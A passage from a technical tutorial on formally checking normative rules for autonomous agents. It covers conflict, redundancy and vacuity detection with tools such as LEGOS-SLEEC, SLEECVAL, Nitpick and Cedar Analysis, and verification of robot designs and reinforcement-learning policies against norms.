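Unlike Nitpick, LEGOS needs no limit on the number of objects or the length of time. Every solution of an FOL* formula is finite, so a program can check it directly, but a verdict of "unsatisfiable" has to hold for finite domains of every size. To establish this, the solver derives a weaker set of formulas without quantifiers, as Feng, Marsso and Chechik (2024) explain in *Diagnosis via Proofs of Unsatisfiability for First-Order Logic with Relational Objects*. If the weaker set has no solution, the original has none either.

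Because traces are finite, N-Check also rejects rules that an agent could obey only by running forever. Suppose the agent must lock the database between one and ten hours after each time it unlocks it, and unlock it between one and ten hours after each time it locks it. A real agent could keep alternating forever, but every finite trace ends with an unfulfilled duty, so the check would report a vacuous conflict.

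### Conflicts that depend on the situation

Open and Wait conflict every time a dressed user makes a request, but many conflicts are rarer. Calinescu and colleagues give an example for the care robot ALMI. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. The earlier rule about falls bans the call for four minutes if the person does not assent. Suppose the person falls at minute 0 and does not assent, and the alarm sounds at minute 1. The robot must call by minute 3 but must not call until after minute 4.

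Adding the alarm as a fact doesn't expose this conflict, because the solver can find a trace with an alarm, a call and no fall, and it then reports that the formulas are satisfiable. Exposing the conflict requires checking whether there is a situation in which every possible continuation breaks a rule. A situation is everything that has happened up to the trigger, and it may also fix some later measurements. A satisfiability query checks only whether some complete trace satisfies the formulas, so it can't directly express a condition on every continuation.

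N-Check replaces this question with a simpler one about the moment of the trigger. A duty is forced if the agent has no other way to comply, such as a fallback it can use. A duty is blocked if a forced duty contradicts it for all the time that remains. When the alarm sounds at minute 1, the ban on calls is forced and lasts past the deadline for the call, so the call is blocked. If the alarm sounds at minute 3 instead, the call is due by minute 5 and the robot can make it after the ban ends. Whether a duty is forced can depend on which others are blocked, and vice versa, so LEGOS expands these definitions only as far as a query needs.

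Feng and colleagues prove that every situation found in this way is a real conflict. The converse fails, because a ban may begin only after the trigger. The following rules for the dressing robot adapt their example:

```
when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 50 minutes
when OpenCurtainRequest then not StartDressing within 10 minutes
when BathFinished then StartDressing within 30 minutes
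when StartDressing then not OpenCurtain within 40 minutes
```

Suppose the robot starts dressing the user at minute −10, and a request and the end of a bath coincide at minute 0. The earlier start bans opening the curtain until minute 30, so the robot has to open it between minutes 30 and 50. But the robot must also start dressing the user again after minute 10 and by minute 30, and any start in that period bans opening the curtain until after minute 50. From minute 0, the robot cannot avoid breaking a rule, yet no duty is blocked at that moment because the second ban has not begun. N-Check would therefore miss the conflict at the time of the request. It would still report a conflict for the last rule, in the situation where dressing starts again and the curtain is still closed.

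Feng and colleagues write that LEGOS-SLEEC, the tool that implements N-Check, produces a proof of correctness when it finds no issues. For situational conflicts, this proof can cover only those in which a duty is already blocked when its rule is triggered.

A reported conflict may also be one that the agent could have avoided by choosing differently earlier, because the definition requires only that the agent has broken no rule so far. Suppose the smoke alarm comes first and the fall one minute later. The conflict arises only if the robot has not called for help by the time of the fall, so a robot that always calls as soon as the alarm sounds will never face it. The report is still useful because, without it, the developers could build a robot that waits until the last minute to call.

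*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a conflict of this kind in a system that monitors patients' vital signs outdoors. A patient withdraws part of their consent to tracking during monitoring. Continuing would breach the new consent profile and stopping would defeat the monitoring goal, so the controller cannot satisfy both. Because the team had recorded which values each rule came from, they could trace the conflict back to those values.

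### Finding the clauses at fault

If a solver reports that formulas are satisfiable, it also returns a trace that anyone can check. "Unsatisfiable" comes with no such evidence, and solvers are complicated programs that contain bugs. LEGOS therefore records a proof, in which each step lists the earlier steps it depends on. For the curtain, the proof might look like this:

1. Open (input)
2. Wait (input)
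3. A dressed user makes a request at some moment (input)
4. Call this request a₁ (from 3)
5. There is an opening b₁ at most 30 minutes after a₁ (from 1 and 4)
6. b₁ is not within 40 minutes after a₁ (from 2, 4 and 5)
7. Contradiction (from 5 and 6)

A separate program checks the proof backwards from the contradiction and discards whatever the contradiction doesn't need. If a step derives A > C from A > B, B > C and C > 5, the program drops C > 5 and any rule needed only for that fact. It then maps the remaining steps back to the original text and highlights the trigger events, conditions, responses and time limits involved. In our example, it would highlight the requests and openings in both rules, the condition about dress, and the numbers 30 and 40, but nothing from the dressing robot's other rules.

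To diagnose a situational conflict, N-Check first obtains the situation as a trace, then adds it to the rules as facts and derives a proof that the rules and facts together are unsatisfiable. The user sees what happened and which clauses conflict. Insufficiency involves no contradiction, so N-Check instead gives a trace in which the unwanted behaviour occurs although every rule holds.

A proof gives one sufficient cause of a conflict, but there may be others. If a third rule also required the curtain to stay closed for an hour, the proof might use Wait and not the third rule. Someone who repaired only the highlighted clauses would then still have a conflict.

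The 2025 paper *LEGOS-SLEEC* improves how the tool presents these diagnoses. The earlier version printed every measure at every moment, but the new one shows only the measures in the triggers and defeaters of the conflicting rules. For one ALMI conflict, this cut the measures from 15 to 3. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer each resolved issues with both versions, and all four were faster with the new one. This is weak evidence that the new diagnoses help, because each person worked on different cases with the two versions and the new tool also autocompletes code. For insufficiency, the tool now lists rules that mention the same events. This helped when the list had three rules but less when it had nine.

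### Nine systems and 233 rules

Feng and colleagues tested N-Check on rules for nine systems, including a hospital triage robot, a forest-protection drone, an autonomous car and ALMI. Eight people wrote the rules: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. For each system, one or two technical people worked with one to four others and reviewed the rules by hand before N-Check analyzed them. ALMI had the largest set, with 39 rules. According to the Normative Requirements Repository's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)*, these came from a computer scientist, an engineer and two specialists in moral psychology, one of whom also has expertise in law.

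| Fault | Found | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 | An earlier tool, AutoCheck, also found none |
| Situational conflict | 20 | Each involved two or three rules; eight came from a driver-monitoring system |
| Redundancy | 8 | None was intentional |
| Restrictiveness | 2 | Both in the driver-monitoring system |
| Insufficiency | 38 | At least one in every system |

Feng and colleagues report 62 issues in total. That figure matches the table if the 38 insufficiencies include the six that the rules' writers judged spurious, but the paper's detailed results list those six separately, which brings the total to 68. *LEGOS-SLEEC* later reports 40 issues for 233 rules. The exact total is therefore uncertain, but more than half of the issues were gaps in the rules rather than clashes between them.

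The situational conflicts are the best evidence for the method. Each depended on the values of only two or three out of 20 to 33 measures, and people had already reviewed the rules without noticing the conflicts. Checking a system took less than 50 seconds on a laptop. The absence of vacuous conflicts is weaker evidence, because Feng and colleagues attribute it to the manual review. AutoCheck also found none in all nine cases, but this agreement doesn't test whether either tool would find a conflict that exists.

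All the people who wrote the rules were co-authors of the paper, although the team kept them separate from the developers. The rule writers also decided which concerns were spurious and whether the diagnoses were helpful, and no control group worked without the tool. Feng and colleagues did not compare the number of faults N-Check found with the numbers from earlier tools, because those tools define faults differently. They also didn't estimate how many faults N-Check missed, but it missed some in the nine rule sets where GPT-4's suggestions later exposed further faults.

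### Comparing rules in pairs

*Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents* (Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues, 2023) introduced SLEECVAL, which translates each rule into a process in tock-CSP. This is a formal language for systems that interact over time, in which an event called "tock" marks each unit of time. For each pair of rules that share an event or measure, the model checker FDR4 examines the behaviour that both allow.

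A conflict appears as a deadlock, a point at which nothing further can happen. In one example, a rule requires a robot to open the curtains within three seconds of a request, and another forbids this if the user is undressed. FDR4 returns a trace with a request, an undressed user and three tocks. Time can't advance because the deadline has arrived, and the robot can't open the curtains because the user is undressed. To test for redundancy, FDR4 checks whether adding one rule to the other excludes any further behaviour.

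| System | Rules | Conflicts | Redundancies | Time for all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dressing robot | 9 | 4 | 2 | Under 30 seconds |
| Firefighting drone | 7 | 1 | 7 | Under 70 seconds |

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of rules, and Getir Yaman and colleagues estimate that checking 100 to 200 rules would take tens of minutes. Eight people who tried the tool found the language intuitive but wanted clearer messages than FDR4's raw output.

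SLEECVAL's restriction to pairs of rules is a bigger drawback than its speed. It would not detect that Open is redundant, because Open is redundant given Signal and Follow together but not given either one alone. It can also report a conflict between two rules when a third rule prevents the situation in which they would clash. Calinescu and colleagues nevertheless regard the pairwise method and LEGOS-SLEEC as complementary. The pairwise method, which the SLEEC-TK toolkit automates, covers the timed interaction of two rules, and LEGOS-SLEEC covers the whole rule set. The 2026 tutorial by Ribeiro and colleagues places such checks between eliciting the rules and verifying the robot's design.

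Anyone who uses both SLEECVAL and LEGOS-SLEEC should give every response a time limit, because the two tools treat a missing limit differently. SLEECVAL's dressing robot has these rules:

```
RuleC  when DressingStarted then DressingFinished
RuleD  when DressingStarted then DressingFinished within 2 minutes
```

RuleC sets no time limit. SLEECVAL therefore lets the robot finish at any time, which makes RuleD stricter and RuleC redundant. N-Check treats a response without a limit as due at once, so RuleC is stricter and RuleD is redundant. A team that deleted the redundant rule would therefore keep RuleD if it used SLEECVAL and RuleC if it used N-Check. The three-second conflict would also disappear in N-Check if the ban had no time limit, because the ban would apply only at the moment of the request and the robot could open the curtains a second later. *Specification, Validation and Verification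 of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Getir Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller account of the language and removes part of the problem by requiring a limit on every ban.

### Repairing the curtain rules

The proof for the curtain identifies the clauses that clash, but not which one the team should change. To compare repairs, we need to know what the rules are for. Suppose we want a dressed user to be able to get the curtain opened within 30 minutes, and we don't want the robot to open it within 30 minutes of a request from an underdressed user. We can state these as a wanted and an unwanted behaviour, and rerun all the checks after each change.

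| Repair | Conflict that the robot can't avoid | Can a dressed user get the curtain opened in time? | Can the robot open it for an underdressed user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Every request from a dressed user | No | No |
| Add an exception: Wait applies only to underdressed users | An underdressed user asks, gets dressed and asks again within 10 minutes | Yes | No |
| Change a deadline: Wait lasts 20 minutes | A dressed user asks again 10 to 20 minutes later | Yes | Yes |
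| Rank the rules: Open takes priority over Wait | None | Yes | Yes |
| Delete Open | None | No | No |
| Delete Wait | None | Yes | Yes |

None of these repairs passes every check. The exception stops Open and Wait from applying to the same request, but they can still conflict when the user makes two requests in a row. If the user asks while underdressed at minute 0, the curtain must stay closed until after minute 40. If she gets dressed and asks again at minute 5, the robot must open it by minute 35.

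Shortening the ban to 20 minutes leaves the robot ten minutes to comply. But if the user asks again at minute 15, a new ban covers those ten minutes. The shorter ban also lets the robot open the curtain for an underdressed user at minute 25.

SLEEC has no way to rank rules, so a company would have to write the ranking as an exception or build it into the software that enforces the rules. For ALMI, Calinescu and colleagues describe a guardrail that lets a smoke alarm override the ban on calls. A checker given only the rules will still report the conflict. Giving Open priority in the curtain example is dangerous because if the user asks while dressed, then undresses and asks again, the first request still takes priority and the robot opens the curtain. Giving Wait priority has the same effect as deleting Open, since every request triggers Wait.

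A better repair combines the exception with a fallback:

```
Open   when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
       otherwise ExplainDelay
       unless underDressed
Wait   when OpenCurtainRequest and underDressed
       then not OpenCurtain within 40 minutes
```

If a ban is still running when the 30 minutes are up, the robot explains the delay. The rules now have no conflict, neither is redundant, and both of our checks on behaviour pass. But the rules allow the robot to leave the curtain closed for no good reason, as long as it explains the delay. They also don't protect a user who undresses after asking, because they test how the user is dressed only at the moment of a request. An insufficiency check would find either problem only if someone had thought to describe it as an unwanted behaviour.

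A published repair has a similar flaw. To resolve ALMI's conflict between the fall and the smoke alarm, Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calls to one minute. This works if the fall comes first. If the alarm sounds at minute 0 and the person falls at minute 1, the call is due by minute 2, which is also when the ban ends. The conflict remains under N-Check's definition, although a robot that calls within the first minute avoids it. An exception for fires would be safer, but the robot would need a measure that records whether an alarm is active.

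In the nine-system study, 60% of the repairs added a rule, 23% refined one, 10% deleted one and 7% merged rules. The team for the autonomous car started with 19 rules and added 20 to resolve 11 issues. Each new rule can conflict with any of the others, yet Feng and colleagues report no results for the repaired sets. The people who wrote the rules asked for suggested repairs, which *LEGOS-SLEEC* still lists as future work. Rule sets may also change after deployment. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcement system that allows people to add and remove SLEEC rules while a drone is operating. The checks would then have to run again before each new rule takes effect.

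## Test whether each norm does any work

The robot's rules Open and Wait passed a plain consistency test because a trace where nobody asks for the curtain satisfies both. Norms in deontic logic can also hold vacuously. A model of the records agent's norms shows that they can all be true together, but some may be true without affecting what the agent may do.

### Four kinds of emptiness

Each example below adds something to N1, N2, N3 and the definition that emailing a record to an outsider discloses it (e → d). The letter l stands for "the log contains the disclosure".

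| Kind of emptiness | Example | What to request from the model finder |
|---|---|---|
| The condition can't arise | N3, after the company has removed every channel for disclosing a record | A world where d is true |
| The content is unavoidable | "The agent must log every disclosure", when the mail server, its only outside channel, logs all messages | A world where d is true and l is false |
| Nobody can use the permission compliantly | "The agent may email a record to an outside auditor", alongside N1 | A world where e is true and the agent obeys every other norm |
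| The premises are inconsistent | "The agent must email a record to an outside auditor", alongside N1 | A model of the norms, the domain theory and any assumed facts |

The healthy answer is a model in every row. If Nitpick finds none, there may still be a larger one, so the next step is to have Sledgehammer try to prove the opposite:

```
lemma "∃w. d w"  nitpick [satisfy, user_axioms] oops
lemma "∀w. ¬ d w"  sledgehammer
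```

Once no world contains a disclosure, N3 and O(¬n/d) are both true only because no world could be a counterexample to either. The missing channels also make N1 impossible to violate. If several norms become idle at once, the domain theory is the first thing to check, because it may omit a channel the agent still has. For example, the agent may have lost its email tool but still be able to copy records to a shared folder.

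A norm that requires something unavoidable is always redundant. In system E, Parent and Benzmüller include an axiom that makes anything true in every world obligatory under every condition. But a redundancy check also flags norms that an agent can break, such as the ban on emailing records, which follows from N1. Searching for a violation distinguishes the two kinds of norm, because only the second kind can be violated.

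The unusable permission is a contradiction in SDL, because Pe requires an ideal world with an email, and that email would be a disclosure. In a policy language where prohibitions override permissions, there is no contradiction, and the permission has no effect. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example in the access-control language Cedar. One policy permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, but another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers, so every refund the first policy permits is forbidden. Whoever wrote the prohibition may have meant refunds above $500.

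Inconsistent premises make every claim provable, as we saw with explosion. This can happen even with a consistent norm set if a query describes a situation that the definitions rule out. Suppose we ask whether the agent must notify the customer if it emails a record to an outsider without disclosing it. Emailing a record to an outsider is disclosure by definition, so a prover can confirm the duty to notify, and it could also confirm a duty to stay silent.

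Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks*, part of the documentation for a tool that verifies blockchain programs, gives a less obvious example of a rule that passes because no run reaches its assertion. The assertion is that the recipient's balance is positive after a deposit and then a transfer. The deposit fails unless the caller attaches money, and the transfer fails if the caller does. The rule uses the same settings for both calls, so one of them always fails. Each query about norms therefore needs its own consistency check that includes all the query's assumptions.

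### When no world is ideal

The logic itself can also make norms hold vacuously. Everything is obligatory and nothing is permitted at a world with no ideal worlds. If someone encodes SDL in Isabelle without axiom D, Nitpick can use a single such world as a model of Oe, O¬d and the definition e → d, although no agent can obey both norms.

The formula P⊤, where ⊤ is a tautology, detects this. It is true exactly at worlds with at least one ideal world, so requiring it at every world has the same effect as D. Any permission in the norm set gives partial protection, since it can be true only at a world that has an ideal world.

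This problem also matters when software learns the ideal worlds instead of receiving them from a person. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (Sulc, 2026) describes neural networks that learn the degree to which each situation is permitted, from 0 to 1. In one example, a car is waiting at a red light, and waiting longer has the value 1, driving off on green 0.9, and driving through on red 0.6. The rule "if the light is red, the car does not move" therefore holds only to degree 0.4, and training on the rule lowers the value of driving through on red.

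Lowering all three values to 0 would also make the rule completely true, but then moving would not be permitted even on green. Sulc's method also trains on examples of compliant driving, which count against that solution. It mostly doesn't impose conditions such as D during training, but measures afterwards how well the learned values satisfy them. That measurement is essential for norms because values can satisfy the rules perfectly while permitting nothing.

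### When no world is best

In system E, if no p-world counts as best, O(q/p) is true for every q. Whether any p-world counts as best depends on the ranking and on the rule for "best". The opt rule counts a p-world as best if it is "optimal", meaning at least as good as every p-world, while the max rule only requires it to be "maximal", meaning that no p-world is strictly better.

| The p-worlds | Best under opt | Best under max |
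|---|---|---|
| One world, not ranked at least as good as itself | None | That world |
| Two worlds, neither at least as good as the other | None | Both |
| Three worlds in a circle, each strictly better than the next | None | None |

The first row is possible, though it looks absurd, because system E doesn't require a world to be at least as good as itself, and a model finder may use any structure that the axioms allow. A query in Parent and Benzmüller's published library tests whether the two rules always agree, and Nitpick finds a counterexample with one world. In a one-world model, the rules can disagree only if that world is not at least as good as itself. If p is true there and q is false, O(q/p) is true under the opt rule and false under the max rule.

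A more realistic case has two incomparable worlds. After a leak, the agent could notify the customer at once or wait while the police investigate, and the company may not have decided which is better. Under the opt rule, O(n/d) and O(¬n/d) are then both true, along with every other obligation conditional on d. Under the max rule, neither is true, so the agent may notify or wait. The max rule is better for norms that leave questions undecided.

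A circle defeats both rules. It needs at least three worlds, which is why the library's countermodel to the principle that duties under a possible condition don't conflict has three worlds under the max rule. Majority votes can produce one. Suppose three departments rank email, phone and letter as ways to notify a customer:

- Legal: email, phone, letter.
- Support: phone, letter, email.
- Security: letter, email, phone.

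Two of the three voters prefer email to phone, two prefer phone to letter, and two prefer letter to email. If a norm set ranks worlds by these majority votes, there is no best way to notify, so every obligation conditional on sending a notice holds vacuously.

Our Isabelle file contained the axiom `Best`, which ensures that every possible condition has a best world under the opt rule. The axiom prevents all three cases, but it also makes every pair of worlds comparable, because when a condition is true at exactly two worlds, one must be at least as good as the other. The opt and max rules therefore coincide. A company that wants to leave some outcomes unranked should use the max rule and require only that every possible condition has a maximal world.

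The formula O(⊥/p), where ⊥ is a contradiction, is true exactly when no p-world counts as best, either because p is impossible or because the p-worlds include no best one. If this formula follows from the norms and the domain theory, every obligation with the condition p is vacuous.

### Vacuity detection in hardware verification

Engineers who verify computer chips have studied this problem since the 1990s. They use model checkers, which test whether every possible run of a system satisfies a formula about events over time. If a run breaks the formula, the checker returns that run, but if the formula holds, most tools return nothing further, so the user can't see why it holds. Ilan Beer and colleagues proposed an efficient method for detecting empty successes in a restricted class of formulas, and *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, by Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi, extended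 it to more expressive ones.

Suppose a chip satisfies the formula "every request is eventually followed by a grant". To test whether grants matter, we replace "is eventually followed by a grant" with something that is always false, which gives the stronger formula "there is never a request". If the chip satisfies this too, the original formula holds only because nobody sends requests. If it doesn't, the checker returns a run that contains a request. The original formula holds in that run, so the user gets an example of a request followed by a grant.

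The general method has three steps:

1. Choose one part of the formula.
2. Replace it with "false" if it stands under an even number of negations, or with "true" if it stands under an odd number. This gives the strongest version of the formula that changing the part can produce.
3. Check the new formula. If it still holds, the part does no work in this system.

The condition of an "if" counts as negated, because "if p then q" means "not p, or q". Replacing "request" with "true" therefore gives "there is always another grant to come". A chip that satisfies this formula keeps issuing grants whether or not anyone requests them.

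The checks above require a system, but a company wants to test its norms before the agent exists. In *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues adapt the method to a specification on its own. They call a formula inherently vacuous if it is equivalent to its strengthened version. Suppose one requirement says that a grant eventually follows whenever the system is busy, and another says that a grant eventually follows whenever it isn't. Together they mean only that there is always another grant to come, so "busy" doesn't affect their combined meaning. Because "busy" occurs once with a negation and once without, neither "true" nor "false" is the right replacement everywhere. The strengthened version instead requires the formula to hold whatever values replace "busy".

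A formula is inherently vacuous exactly when every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. If a part of the formula doesn't affect its meaning, that part can't affect whether any system satisfies it. For the other direction, suppose that each part matters in at least one system that satisfies the formula. We can combine these systems into a larger one that may start as any of them. The larger system also satisfies the formula, but not vacuously, because every part matters there. For linear temporal logic, a standard language for such formulas, detecting inherent vacuity needs only a polynomial amount of memory, as does testing satisfiability.

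### Strengthening norms

The same replacements show which parts of the records agent's norms have no effect. In SDL, N1 is O¬d and N2 is O(¬d → ¬n). The condition ¬d in N2 counts as negated, so we replace it with "true" and get O¬n. By axiom K, this already follows from N1 and N2. The condition "if it does not disclose a record" therefore has no effect, although N2 itself isn't redundant. The warning is useful because it shows that the ban on notices stays in force after a leak.

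If N3 is written as O(d → n), replacing n with "false" gives O¬d, which is N1. The duty to send a notice therefore adds nothing to the norms. A redundancy check would also flag this version of N3, but the replacement shows which part of the formula has no effect.

Parts of a permission can also have no effect. Suppose the policy contains "The agent may read the file" and "The agent may read or delete the file", with the second written as P(r ∨ x). Replacing x with "false" gives Pr, which the policy already includes, so the words "or delete" add nothing. This is the free choice paradox again.

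In a conditional obligation O(q/p), replacing q with "false" gives O(⊥/p), the test for a missing best world. But replacing p with "true" doesn't give a stronger norm, because system E allows exceptions, so O(n/⊤) can be true while O(n/d) is false. We therefore have to check both that the original norm set implies the changed one and that the changed set implies the original.

A positive result does not always indicate a problem, as N2 shows. If the ranking is transitive, N1 together with O(¬n/¬d) is equivalent in system E to N1 together with O¬n, so the test again flags the condition of N2. The redundant condition is harmless here because what the agent must do after a leak depends on O(n/d).

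### Tools that run these checks

Some commercial tools already check for vacuity. Certora's tool does so only when the user requests it, and Certora's *Vacuity* warns that without these checks the tool will mark a rule with contradictory premises as verified, although the result is meaningless. A "basic" setting checks for such premises and for claims about a program's reachable states that would hold in any state. An "advanced" setting also checks for claims that are always true, premises that exclude nothing, and unnecessary parts of a claim.

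For example, if x is a whole number that can't be negative, the claim "if x < 5 then x ≥ 0" holds whether or not x is less than 5, and "if x < 0 then x ≥ 5" holds because x is never less than 0. Certora recommends starting with the basic setting because some of the rules that the advanced setting flags are fine.

For AI agents, the closest equivalent is Cedar Analysis, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) released as open source in June 2025. It translates Cedar policies into formulas for an SMT solver. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* lists four faults that its command-line tool detects:

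- a permission that another permission already covers;
- a permission whose condition can never be true;
- a permission that prohibitions cancel entirely;
- a policy set that denies every request for some type of action.

According to AWS, its developers have used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the translation is correct, so a result with no faults holds for every possible request, and any reported fault corresponds to at least one real request.

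AWS runs this analysis automatically in AgentCore, its platform for AI agents, where a gateway checks each tool call against Cedar policies. When a developer attaches policies to the gateway, the analysis examines the whole set, and the attachment fails if it finds an error. One of AWS's examples permits a refund only if the customer's tier is both gold and platinum. The policy's author meant "or", a mistake that AWS says both people and language models make. Another example permits a bulk discount if the order is for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100, so the condition excludes nothing. These checks would suit the records agent's permissions and prohibitions, but Cedar can't express N3, the agent's duty to send a breach notice, so that norm needs the Isabelle queries.

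### A checklist of queries

The order matters, because inconsistent premises make every later proof worthless, and an impossible condition makes it impossible to violate a norm.

| Step | Query | Expected answer | Otherwise, suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do the norms and the domain theory have a model in which every world has an ideal (SDL) or every possible condition has a best world (system E)? | A model | Conflicting norms |
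| 2 | Is there still a model if we add a realistic set of facts, including violations? | A model | A conflict under those facts, or a bad translation of a contrary-to-duty norm |
| 3 | For each condition p, can p be true? | A model | A vacuous norm or a mistake in the domain theory |
| 4 | For each obligation O(q/p), can p be true and q false? | A model | Unavoidable content |
| 5 | For each permission, can the agent use it and obey every other norm? | A model | A prohibition that cancels the permission |
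| 6 | For each norm, does it follow from the others? | A countermodel | Redundancy or a bad translation |
| 7 | For each part of a norm, is the norm set equivalent to one with that part strengthened? | A countermodel | An idle condition or response |
| 8 | For each safeguard, can the assumptions of the query be true together? | A model | An empty proof |
| 9 | Does the safeguard follow from them? | A proof | A missing norm |

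Step 3 should cover both single conditions and combinations of them, such as a disclosure during a police hold. For timed rules, the tests for vacuous conflicts and redundancy serve the same purpose as steps 3 and 6. None of the steps shows whether a particular agent will ever trigger a norm, since the agent may avoid the condition.

### Idle norms worth keeping

A flagged norm isn't always a mistake. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which the people verifying a system did not regard every detected vacuity as a problem. The same applies to norms, especially those that guard against later changes.

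Cedar denies any request that no policy permits. If the records agent has no permission to email outsiders, a policy that forbids such emails changes nothing, and Cedar Analysis would classify the policy sets with and without it as equivalent. But in Cedar a prohibition overrides every permission. If a colleague later permits the agent to use its email tool for any purpose, the prohibition will still protect customers' records. N3 is worth keeping for a similar reason after the company removes the agent's outside channels, because someone may restore one. The condition of N2 would also matter again if the company dropped N1.

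In other cases it is better to change the domain theory. The duty to log disclosures is idle only if the mail server logs every message. If the server sometimes fails to do so, the domain theory should allow for this, and the duty will no longer be idle. A company may also want to keep a redundant norm because a law requires it to state the duty explicitly, or because its staff would not work out the duty from the other norms.

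Anyone who keeps an idle norm as a safeguard should test whether it would take effect when needed. For N3, this means deleting the assumption that the agent has no outside channels and repeating steps 3, 4 and 6. N3 passes if the agent can now disclose a record without sending a notice and N3 does not follow from the other norms. If N3 is still idle, it does not work as a safeguard. The company should also record next to N3 which assumption makes it idle, so that whoever restores a channel knows that the agent must again be able to send breach notices.

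## Check the agent against the norms

None of the queries on the checklist is about the agent, so the records agent's norms could pass every query while the agent emails records to strangers. The four main ways to connect a norm set to an agent give different kinds of assurance. For language-model agents whose norms exist only as prose, researchers also search the agents' responses for signs of a conflict.

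| Approach | What it can prove | About which object | What remains assumed or sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify a design | No run breaks the rule | A finite model of the control software | That the software and sensors match the model |
| Verify a learned policy | The policy satisfies a norm with at least a given probability | A table of states, actions and probabilities | That the table matches the world |
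| Train under norms | An optimal policy breaks the norms as little as possible | The training problem | That training reached an optimum |
| Block actions at run time | No forbidden action goes ahead | Actions as the software classifies them | That the classification is right, and that the agent fulfils its duties |
| Stress-test a prose specification | Nothing | – | Responses to generated queries, judged by other models |

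### Verifying a design

Getir Yaman and colleagues verify designs in RoboChart, a notation that describes robot software as state machines. A tool translates the design into tock-CSP, the timed language that they also use to compare rules in pairs. The design conforms to a SLEEC rule if the rule allows the events, their times and the measured values in every trace of the design. Only the events and measures in the rule count, so the robot may do other things in between. The model checker FDR4 checks all the traces and returns one that breaks the rule if any does.

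Their firefighting drone starts its camera when the air is hot and the wind isn't strong, sounds an alarm if someone is nearby, and flies home when its battery runs low. One rule forbids it from flying home within five minutes of the alarm. FDR4 found a trace in which the alarm sounds, one second passes, the battery becomes critical and the drone leaves. A revised rule applies only if the battery is charged when the alarm sounds, and the drone satisfies it without any change to its design. Another rule requires the drone to sound the alarm instead of flying home if someone is nearby and the temperature is above a limit. The drone breaks this rule because it doesn't check again for people before it leaves, so its design has to change.

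The dressing robot broke one of five rules. After an abandoned dressing attempt, the robot has two minutes to agree on a retry with the user. If they don't agree in that time, it must call support, provided the user assents. In the counterexample, the user has also fallen. The design gives the robot one minute to call support about the fall, but the formal rule blocks every support call until the two minutes are over. The two calls have different purposes, but SLEEC events don't record a purpose. A domain expert judged the one-minute deadline too strict, and the proposed solution was to relax it.

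This repair is doubtful because a person who has fallen might wait longer for help. The published rule about falls also requires a call within a minute, so a slower design could break that rule instead. Under N-Check's trace definition, the early call would not be a violation. Giving the two calls separate event names would be better.

The verification covered only two of the drone's nine valid rules and five of the robot's sixteen. The others mention events that the models lack, partly because the researchers encouraged the rule writers to imagine future capabilities. A company shouldn't count skipped rules as passes. If the records agent's design includes disclosures but no way to send a notice, N3 will always fail after a leak.

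Verifying the design covers rare runs that testing would probably miss, but it doesn't show that the camera recognises people or that the code follows the diagram. Language-model agents are harder to verify because no small state machine describes how they choose their next step. A team could instead treat the language model as a component that may make any tool call at any time. A rule then holds only if the surrounding software enforces it, for example with an approval step before each export or a timer that sends overdue notices. A proof that the rule holds would therefore not depend on the language model's behaviour.

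### Verifying a learned policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. Researchers usually describe its environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. A policy specifies which action to take in each state.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, verify obligations in a logic called expected act utilitarianism. In this logic, an agent ought to ensure p if every action with the highest expected value guarantees p. They add a version for whole policies, in which the agent ought to ensure p if p holds in every course of events that an optimal policy allows. The statement p can include a probability, such as "with probability at least 0.75, the drone never enters the playground".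 Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute a policy with the highest expected reward.
2. Delete all transitions that depend on actions the policy doesn't choose.
3. Use the model checker Storm to test whether p holds in what remains.

This "ought" differs from the O of SDL. N1 is in force whatever the records agent's goals are, but here an obligation exists only if the reward already leads an optimal agent to fulfil it. In the main example, a drone carries hazardous material to a hospital, and the reward favours a short route over a playground, so by this definition the drone has no obligation to avoid the playground. This result still helps designers, because it shows that the reward doesn't produce the behaviour they want. It doesn't cover an agent whose learned policy is not optimal, unless someone runs the third step on that policy.

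If the test fails, a second algorithm changes the policy but not the reward. When the probability of compliance is below the threshold, the most successful version of the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise that probability. Otherwise it adjusts the policy to raise the expected reward. With a threshold of 0.75, the drone's expected reward settled at almost 120, compared with 142 for the unconstrained policy. Its probability of avoiding the playground hovered around 0.75, although 0.998 was achievable. The company therefore has to set the threshold at the level of safety it wants, because the algorithm gives up any safety above that level for more reward.

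Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also check a contrary-to-duty obligation. The drone ought to move to a checkpoint, but if the wind pushes it north instead, it ought to return to the start. They force the drone north and evaluate the second obligation from there. The two obligations don't conflict because they apply at different moments, as in the solutions to Chisholm's paradox that attach times to obligations.

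The largest test modeled balancing a pole on a cart as an MDP with 50,000 states. Checking an obligation took 21 to 25 seconds in the published examples. A program had built the MDP from sample runs of a random policy, so the verdicts are proofs about an approximation of the real system, and their value for that system depends on how accurate the approximation is.

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, start from a compliant policy and change one action at a time. They accept a change if it raises the expected reward and passes a compliance test. They offer a proof that the process ends with a compliant policy that no single permitted change can improve, though a better policy may exist. In one experiment with six states, a version with random exploration found the best compliant policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

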